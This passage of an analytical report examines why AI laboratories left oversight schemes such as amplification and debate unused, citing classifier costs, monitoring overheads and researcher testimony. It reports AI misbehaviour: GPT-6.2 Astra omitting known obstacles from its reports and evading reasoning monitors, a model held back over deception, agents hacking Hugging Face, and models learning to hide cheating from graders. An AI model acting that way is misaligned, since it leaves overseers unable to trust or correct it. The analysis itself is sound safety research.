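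Laboratories would probably have paid for amplification's computing too, even after release, if it had improved answers as much. The second prediction implies this, since competition should favour costly methods that improve the product. It also counts against the simplest form of the cost explanation. When OpenAI tried splitting questions on whole novels, the summaries were well below human quality, and customers would not have wanted them however much laboratories were willing to spend on computing.

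If a model already reasons before answering, a laboratory can use some of that reasoning for safety at little extra expense. Deliberative alignment, which Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2024, teaches a model to recall the company's safety rules and work out how they apply to a request. To make the training examples, a model reads the rules with each request and writes out its reasoning and answer, and a second model discards the poor examples. The model being trained learns from the rest without seeing the rules, so it has to remember them. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which a judge model with access to the rules scores the answers.

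The method does not require anyone to write sample answers. The researchers reported that their models gave fewer harmful answers and also refused fewer legitimate requests. Needless refusals annoy customers, so even a laboratory that cared about safety only for the sake of its reputation would have had a reason to adopt the method. OpenAI used it in o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models released in 2025.

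### Alignment data before the final training

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports that Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment are now common at leading laboratories. Both methods change a model after it has learned from large amounts of text. Tice and colleagues tested whether that text itself could make a model behave better or worse, since much of what people write about AI describes systems that deceive or seize power.

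Researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. For one version, they added synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and stories, in which an AI system faces a tempting choice and behaves well. These made up about 1 per cent of the training text. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned action. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on the added documents. On scenarios drawn from textbooks, for which nobody had written matching documents, the share of misaligned choices fell from 40 to 6 per cent.

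Most of the benefit was available late and cheaply. In one version the documents appeared only in a final billion tokens, half of them synthetic. After both had gone through the same further training as a chatbot, this version chose the misaligned action 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent when the documents had appeared throughout. Each full run took about 20,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, so an extra billion tokens would take about

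$$20{,}000 \times \frac{1}{550} \approx 36$$

hours, or roughly 100 dollars at an assumed 3 dollars an hour. Writing the documents costs extra.

The loss of capability is harder to dismiss. Average scores on seven standard tests fell from 49 per cent to between 45 and 47. Tice and colleagues call this a minimal safety tax and say general knowledge was largely unaffected, but on MMLU, which they used to test general knowledge, the two versions that received the documents late fell from 53 to 47 per cent. They trained each version only once, so some of the drop may be due to chance. A company whose customers compare models on differences of a few points would care much more about those six points than about 36 hours of computing.

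Tice and colleagues argue that laboratories are more likely to implement safety techniques with a low tax, meaning techniques that sacrifice little capability and are easy to fit into existing training. This is plausible as advice to researchers, but they gave no example of a technique that a laboratory had rejected because of its tax, and their own models were far smaller than commercial ones. OpenAI attributes some of GPT-6 Astra's better alignment to changes in pretraining data, but it hasn't published enough to tell whether it added documents like those Tice and colleagues used.

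### How much of amplification is already in use

A reasoning model works through a problem in many smaller steps, as the team of copies does in amplification, and laboratories distil the results into other models. DeepSeek, for instance, trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written with R1's help. One could fairly describe this as amplification with a single copy consulting itself.

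Reasoning models resemble amplification less closely in how they are supervised. In amplification, the model is trained to match the team's combined answer, so nobody has to know the right answer beforehand. Reasoning models learn mainly from whether their final answer earns a reward. If the question is whether a chemical plant is safe, long reasoning does not establish which answer should be rewarded.

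No one has to approve the steps in a model's written reasoning, whereas amplification relies on each part being easy to get right. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) likens this reasoning to the model's internal activity, which may contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave. DeepSeek's smaller, distilled models still wrote out their reasoning, so distillation moved this slow process to a cheaper model without removing it.

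Constitutional AI comes closer to amplification. The model drafts an answer, criticises and revises it using principles supplied by people, and then learns to produce the revised answer at the first attempt. This is one round of amplification followed by distillation. The method lacks the repetition that would let each improved model help with harder questions than the last.

AI judges raise the same issue for recursive reward modelling. Kenton and colleagues expect each generation of models to supply rewards for the next, much like the chain of assistants in that scheme, but with people only setting the rules and auditing the results. Leike and colleagues arguably always meant the person's share of the work to shrink. But if nobody checks an early judge carefully, its blind spots can pass to every model it trains. In the DeepMind experiment, a single AI judge without a debate was easy to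 fool.

By a strict definition, laboratories have adopted none of these schemes. At most, they have adopted the parts that improve their products and left out those meant mainly to keep supervision accurate. The cost of computing does not explain this choice, because long reasoning, which they did adopt, is among the most expensive things they do.

### Safety classifiers

Safety classifiers help show which costs laboratories will accept for safety alone, because they do almost nothing for ordinary customers. They are separate models that monitor conversations and block answers about, for example, making chemical weapons. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

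Anthropic described the first version of its classifier system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The system increased the computing needed for answers by 23.7 per cent and the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers* presented the system as practical, but Cunningham, Wei and colleagues wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that the same overhead and refusals had "limited the deployment viability" of the system.

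Anthropic researchers, including Jan Leike, had a safety method that blocked most attacks and named its cost as an obstacle to using it, which is unusually direct evidence for the cost explanation. Cost did not prevent its use altogether, since Anthropic put classifiers of this type on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before it had the cheaper version.

The old classifiers examined a user's request and the model's answer separately, so attackers could set up a code in the request and get an answer that looked harmless on its own. Cunningham and colleagues replaced them with a single classifier that read the whole exchange, which was harder to fool but cost 50 per cent more to run. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, which passed on only about a tenth of the traffic. Finally, they replaced this smaller classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the main model already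 produces while writing, and also used a probe to help the second stage.

| Version | Extra computing | Serious jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 23.7% | 1.9 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | About 36% | 0.9 |
| Two stages | About 7% | 0.9 |
| Two stages with probes | About 1% | 0.5 |

The 36 and 7 per cent figures come from applying the published ratios to the original 23.7 per cent. The jailbreak rates are based on 13, 2, 5 and 1 successful attacks, and the testers worked under somewhat different rules, so only large differences between rows are meaningful. The last version flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic during a trial, which Anthropic describes in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* as an 87 per cent drop in refusals of harmless requests.

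The third prediction was that laboratories would adopt a method after its cost fell. The classifiers support it only loosely, because Anthropic adopted them first and then cut their cost by more than 95 per cent. Once a laboratory decides it needs a safeguard, it evidently has a strong reason to reduce its cost, and its engineers may find savings that nobody foresaw. Debate, which by a rough estimate needs eight times as many training steps, might come to need fewer in the same way.

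### Monitoring and reasoning that graders do not see

In 2026, OpenAI accepted a similar overhead for monitoring its own models. It estimated this overhead at roughly 20 per cent of the computing used to run the monitored models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. Staff get an alert, and if they can't rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes, the company expects them to pause the activity.

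That is close to the overhead that Cunningham and colleagues described as a limit on deployment. But OpenAI gave the figure for training and testing, where customers are not billed for the overhead. Leike's argument that laboratories can bear a higher tax on internal work fits this case, although the computing could otherwise have gone to research that might have produced a better model.

Some of the investigators read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. This works only if the model writes down what it is doing. If an automated grader reads the reasoning during training and penalizes any plan to cheat, the model may learn to leave the plan out and cheat anyway.

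In September 2026, OpenAI published training guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that call for structured safety documentation before any leading laboratory continues a reinforcement learning run. The guidelines also recommend that automated graders should not have access to a model's reasoning, as reported in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

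The rule against letting graders read a model's private reasoning probably saves computing, since the grader has thousands fewer tokens to read. But the company gives up information that might help the grader catch more reward hacking during training and might help the model reason better. The rule also conflicts with process supervision, which rewards the reasoning steps themselves. A laboratory that follows the rule can't apply automated step-by-step marking to private reasoning, even if it can afford to.

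OpenAI has not always kept to the rule. It discovered that graders had accidentally scored the reasoning in some training of recent models. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's analysis of the consequences in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and mostly agreed with it. A published principle is therefore imperfect evidence of what happens in training, even when a company means to follow it.

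A laboratory could also make a model's reasoning more readable by using more computation. In *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, OpenAI reports that a smaller model that thinks for longer can match a larger one that thinks briefly, and is easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more computation per answer, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. Customers would get an equally good answer at a higher cost, which is the kind of tax that Leike expected to put a laboratory at a competitive disadvantage. If laboratories disclosed which size of model they chose and why, their choices would be a good test of the cost explanation.

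### Pauses and withdrawn pledges

OpenAI has also accepted delays, which are harder to present as product development. In July 2026 its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August. It wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI did this alone, and no rule required its rivals to stop too.

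The next month, OpenAI held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model had not met the company's safety standards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, confirms that the company held the model back and acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases.

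The cancellation was a limited loss, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. According to the system card, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the successor performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. OpenAI therefore accepted a delay of some weeks and the loss of whatever training it could not reuse, and the model it then released was in some respects harder to supervise than the one its customers already had.

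These decisions also had commercial reasons. A model that deceives its users is a poor product, and another attack on an outside company could have brought lawsuits and new regulation. The decisions fit the fourth prediction, that laboratories accept costs when failures hurt them.

Other decisions went in the opposite direction, and the companies tied them to competition. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework under which it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to remain more protective than the rival. The news report *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) interpreted this as a response to competitive pressure. The clause is not evidence that OpenAI has lowered a safeguard.

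In February 2026 Anthropic dropped an unconditional pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. Hubinger's test of training competitiveness likewise depends on how far ahead a team is. The change is the clearest published case of a laboratory giving up a safety commitment because keeping it could mean falling behind competitors.

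There is less evidence that companies lose customers by being cautious. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* compares DALL·E 2 with its less restricted rivals, but as Leike said, this shows only a correlation. A company may act on the fear of losing customers whether or not that fear is justified.

Anthropic pledged to stop development, a much larger sacrifice than changing how a model trains. If a debate stage added two weeks to the development of each model, each delay would be about as long as the pause OpenAI accepted in August, but it would recur with every model. OpenAI was responding to a public accident, whereas it may not learn for years of the mistakes that debate and amplification are meant to catch.

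## What researchers said, and the rival explanations

Few of the people who decided how OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic train their models have publicly explained why they left out amplification, debate and the other schemes. Most of the available testimony comes from Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger, three researchers who wanted better supervision. In the statements below, none of them describes a laboratory turning down a working scheme because it cost too much. They talk more about weak models, unclear experiments and human raters who could still do the job.

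### Why RLHF came first

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, explained why he worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He already expected human judgement to become inadequate and saw amplification as a possible remedy. But before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human evaluations was impractical. Amplification and debate also learn from expensive evaluations, so nobody could build them until someone had made the simpler method, RLHF, work. He also thought that a fix for a speculative flaw in RLHF would persuade few people before anyone had used RLHF or seen the flaw.

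He had planned to move on to amplification quickly. He hoped to have RLHF working on language models in the first half of 2018 and a first amplification prototype around the end of that year, but both estimates were about 2.5 times too optimistic. A trial in mid-2017 used an older type of language model than GPT and did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around then and wanted to start with RLHF, then use debate to go beyond it. His team finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, after building a lot of software for it.

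Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. The team improved RLHF until the method seemed ready for production. Some members began applying it to products, and their work became a separate team under Ryan Lowe. Others started on tasks in which people needed AI help with the parts. Christiano left at the start of 2021, and Leike succeeded him.

People did raise cost as an objection, but to RLHF. In 2017, doubters thought human feedback was too expensive, and researchers answered them by making it work. Amplification, debate and impact measures were more ambitious and had to wait. They were still research projects when RLHF was ready for products.

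In the comments on his post, Christiano admitted that he had badly miscalculated how large models had to be before debate and question-splitting would start working in interesting ways. He had expected models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, to be enough, but they had to be roughly a hundred times larger. He wrote that most attempts to go beyond RLHF did not work well with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only later.

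Christiano also had theoretical doubts. In an online discussion around 2021, he recalled thinking until mid-2017 that something like amplification might work without many big changes. By early 2018, months before the paper on amplification appeared, he believed it needed more fundamental ingredients. One difficulty was how a system could learn from a very large dataset, such as examples of translation. A team could divide the data in half, summarise what each half shows and combine the summaries. But the summaries that justify an answer may be too large for a model to memorise, and working them out again for each question may take too much computing.

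These doubts don't explain why OpenAI chose RLHF for its products. Christiano wanted a method that would be safe in the worst case. He recalled that Irving worried less and wanted a method that was good enough in practice. A company interested only in better answers could have ignored the doubts. But OpenAI was evidently not holding back a scheme that its main inventor considered finished.

### A forecast from 2022

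In 2022 a commenter on LessWrong predicted that engineering challenges might keep laboratories from ever building amplification, debate or factored cognition, even if one of them could have prevented disaster. This is close to the cost explanation. As evidence, the commenter wrote that five years after the 2017 paper on human preferences, very few leading AI systems used RLHF, and most relied on even simpler supervision.

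The premise was soon out of date, since RLHF was a key part of training both GPT-4 and Claude by 2023. The forecast about the harder schemes has been correct so far, but that does not show engineering was the reason.

Christiano was less discouraged by engineering difficulty. He complained that Eliezer Yudkowsky often dismissed plans as too complicated to work, including some not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants for the raters. He thought people could build complicated things in small steps, and that almost all such problems get easier once there are results to learn from. RLHF did develop that way, but it produced something useful at each step.

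### Computing for OpenAI's safety team

In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team, led by Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people. The company promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. Leike resigned in May 2024. Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

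Leike also wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". About six people familiar with the team agreed, according to Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*. They said that the team never received anything close to 20 per cent, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

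The promise was vague. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it would get 5 per cent a year for four years, or perhaps 1 or 2 per cent a year at first and most of the rest in the fourth. If OpenAI meant the second schedule, a small share in the first ten months would not have broken its promise, but it disbanded the team before it became clear which one it meant.

The reason for the shortage is also uncertain. Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then lost his influence in the company. Another said the team had been short of computing from the start. If the first account is right, internal politics mattered as well as the price of chips. In their reply to Leike, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, emphasised rigorous testing and learning from experience. Kahn understood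 this as a shift from theoretical work on future models to testing the models under development.

This indirectly supports the cost explanation. A shortage of computing power may have kept OpenAI from finding out whether some schemes worked, and one of Kahn's sources said the shortage had delayed the team's more ambitious ideas. But neither Leike nor the sources said that those ideas included amplification or debate, and the team was asking for computing power to do research, not to train a product.

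A member of the team gave a different reason in an online discussion while the team still existed. Someone had observed that interest in amplification and debate seemed to have fallen, and suggested that the obfuscated-arguments problem was the cause. The team member replied that there had never been good reason to expect these schemes to scale indefinitely, but did not expect the problem to get in the way for a while, and said OpenAI still planned to pursue them. The team member guessed that outsiders had heard little because researchers had lost interest in toy tasks and human-only experiments, while language models had not been good enough to do much beyond writing critiques.

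### Whether people could still judge the work

Leike discussed several of OpenAI's experiments in a 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. He said people could usually tell whether an answer from ChatGPT or Claude was good, so a laboratory could simply pay them for their judgements. He expected this to stop being true eventually.

One experiment tested whether OpenAI's code critic helped people tell working programs from faulty ones without running them or writing tests. People who had the critic did better on average, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'" and hoped that a better model would give a clearer one.

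The other experiment, which he called checkability training, was related to debate. One model tried to solve school mathematics problems correctly, another tried to write convincing wrong solutions, and a small model tried to tell the two apart. People had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They became faster and more accurate as the models' training went on, whereas training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder to judge. But the checkable model performed much worse than it could have with ordinary training.

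That shortfall is a performance tax, and it is the closest Leike's talk comes to directly supporting the cost explanation. He also called the training "messy and brittle", and thought the team had made a mistake by requiring the model to do all its thinking in the text that the small model checked. Letting the model think first and then write a clear solution might have helped, but the team had not tried that. The team had found the tax only in an early version of the method, so it didn't know how much would remain in a better one.

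In another talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike described the proposals for scalable oversight as "kind of ideas". He said nobody really knew how well they worked or what it would take to make them work, and he wanted to build prototypes to find out.

Evan Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, gave the most direct explanation by a laboratory employee in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he published in November 2025 and adapted from a document for his colleagues. He wrote that people could still understand what current models were doing by reviewing their work directly, and that AI help was useful for long, complex records only because there was so much to read. Production alignment training still relied heavily on human review, which he expected to fail once models' work became too sophisticated. He thought models were only now becoming capable enough to get scalable oversight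 "off the ground".

In 2020, affordability was one of Hubinger's tests. Five years later, he mentioned competition only as a reason laboratories might run out of time to solve the hard problems. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, writing about a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, described AI-assisted oversight as a research direction rather than something already in use. Both statements came before DeepMind's 2026 experiment with debate.

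### Five rival explanations

Researchers' statements and the experiments suggest five explanations other than cost. Evidence can distinguish each from the cost explanation only where their predictions differ.

If the schemes were **not yet needed**, laboratories would have left them unused even at no cost. They would adopt them once raters started to approve bad work, beginning with the work that is hardest to check. If cost was the obstacle, laboratories would adopt the schemes when they became cheaper, even if raters were doing well. Leike and Hubinger both support the first explanation for chatbots. It fits code less well, because Leike said that people were not very good at finding bugs, and OpenAI was already training critics to help them. The two explanations are hard to separate when a scheme would improve on human judgement only slightly, because even a small cost would then outweigh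 the gain.

Laboratories would also leave a method unused, however little it cost, if nobody had shown that it worked. A convincing result would then do more to get it used than cheaper chips. In *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), OpenAI said that the idea was at a very early stage and that it had run experiments only on simple toy problems. Later experiments with splitting questions and with debate mostly gave poor or mixed results. Ought's trials discouraged many people, according to *Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?*, a forum question that received no replies. One participant in another discussion thought Ought had chosen experiments that could support a case for safety if they succeeded but could not rule the method out if they failed.

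Here cost is harder to separate from the lack of evidence, because a laboratory has to pay to find out whether a scheme works. If debate needed models a hundred times larger than Christiano expected, an early test would have been far more expensive than he planned. DeepMind's 2026 result may help to separate the two. The lack of evidence was probably the main obstacle if laboratories now adopt debate at its current price, but cost probably mattered more if they wait until the training takes fewer steps.

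Impact measures were never specified for language models, so a larger budget would not have produced a penalty for a chatbot. The missing specification could itself be counted as a labour cost, but only if someone knows how to write one. If this explanation is right, such penalties should appear first where software can record the effects of an action, as it can for agents with tools, even if they cost more to run there. It explains little about debate and question-splitting, since researchers have tried both on language models. Christiano said his own work took another direction because he had thought since 2015 that the simplest plausible approach was to have people evaluate a model's actions by their expected consequences, not to look for a formal definition of low impact.

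If the schemes lost out because their **advocates left or changed priorities**, work on them should stop when those people leave and resume wherever they go. Irving left OpenAI for DeepMind, and Christiano left to work on theory. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* sceptically describes Christiano's later research as an attempt to solve alignment with mathematical proofs. Even before Christiano left, one forum participant had the impression that his team was working more on debate than on amplification. In 2024 Fortune listed eight more people who had left OpenAI, including John Schulman, one of its founders, and Jeffrey Wu, the first author of the book-summary paper.

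But some advocates gained influence. Amodei runs Anthropic, Leike went to work there, and Irving joined DeepMind, which later produced the best evidence for debate. Yet neither company is known to have adopted any of the schemes in full. Departures can therefore explain an interruption at OpenAI better than the lack of adoption across the industry. This explanation also overlaps with cost, because Leike complained of a shortage of computing power.

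Finally, laboratories may have **absorbed parts of the schemes under other names**, such as AI critics, AI judges and long reasoning. A forum commenter noticed that one paper's method, training a language model on the conclusions of its own reasoning, resembles amplification followed by distillation. This explanation predicts that laboratories would take any useful part, even an expensive one, while the cost explanation predicts that they would prefer the cheap parts. The use of long reasoning, which is expensive, supports absorption, and the choice of a single critic over a full debate is compatible with both explanations. The difficulty is that almost any system in which one model helps another slightly resembles one of the schemes.

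Engineering difficulty, the reason given in the 2022 forecast, can count for or against cost as the explanation. If a laboratory knows what to build and needs twenty engineers for a year, the difficulty is a development cost. If it could hire the engineers and still not know why the method fails, as happened when more data made OpenAI's book summaries worse, money is not the main obstacle. Debate is a less clear case, because more computing fixed DeepMind's unstable training but did not stop its critic from attacking correct solutions.

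People also mean different things by the cost of debate. In one online exchange, a participant calculated that debate would multiply costs by eight to ten, not counting the higher cost of larger debaters. Another participant pointed out that this figure seemed to cover a debate about every answer, so it is of little use for estimating the cost of a chatbot that debates only during training.

### How far to trust the speakers

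Christiano was recalling plans from several years earlier, and by then he knew which methods had succeeded. In 2023 he was also defending RLHF against the charge that it had sped up dangerous AI development, which gave him a reason to play down its commercial value. He wrote that RLHF was not yet very important to revenue and that imitation worked nearly as well. These claims fit poorly with the strong preference OpenAI's raters and customers had shown for InstructGPT.

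A commenter objected that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved too, and that ChatGPT's success owed more to its being a free, easy-to-use assistant. The commenter then pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which Microsoft had apparently trained without RLHF and which behaved much worse. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly. People this close to the work disagreed about why RLHF succeeded, so their explanations of why other methods did not should be treated with caution.

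Loyalty and fear can also affect what people say. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their OpenAI shares, or both. OpenAI required departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back shares from anyone who criticised it. Altman said that OpenAI had never done so and was changing the agreements. Few current employees would choose to announce that their company had rejected a safety method to save money. Anthropic's researchers did name cost as an obstacle to their first classifiers, but they did so while presenting a cheaper replacement.

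These accounts also come from only a few people, most of whom were researchers asking for resources. The executives who refused Leike's requests have not explained their reasons in detail, so the fact that most of these accounts don't mention cost is only weak evidence that it did not matter.

In the table below, "strong" means that an experiment or a statement by someone close to the work directly supports the explanation for that scheme. "Weak" means that the support is indirect or that other evidence counts against the explanation, and "absent" means there is no real support. The debate ratings describe the period before August 2026.

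| Explanation | Amplification | Debate | Recursive reward modelling | Impact measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Not yet needed | Strong | Strong | Strong | Absent |
| Not shown to work | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Never specified for language models | Absent | Absent | Absent | Strong |
| Advocates left or changed priorities | Weak | Weak | Weak | Absent |
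| Absorbed in part | Weak | Weak | Strong | Weak |
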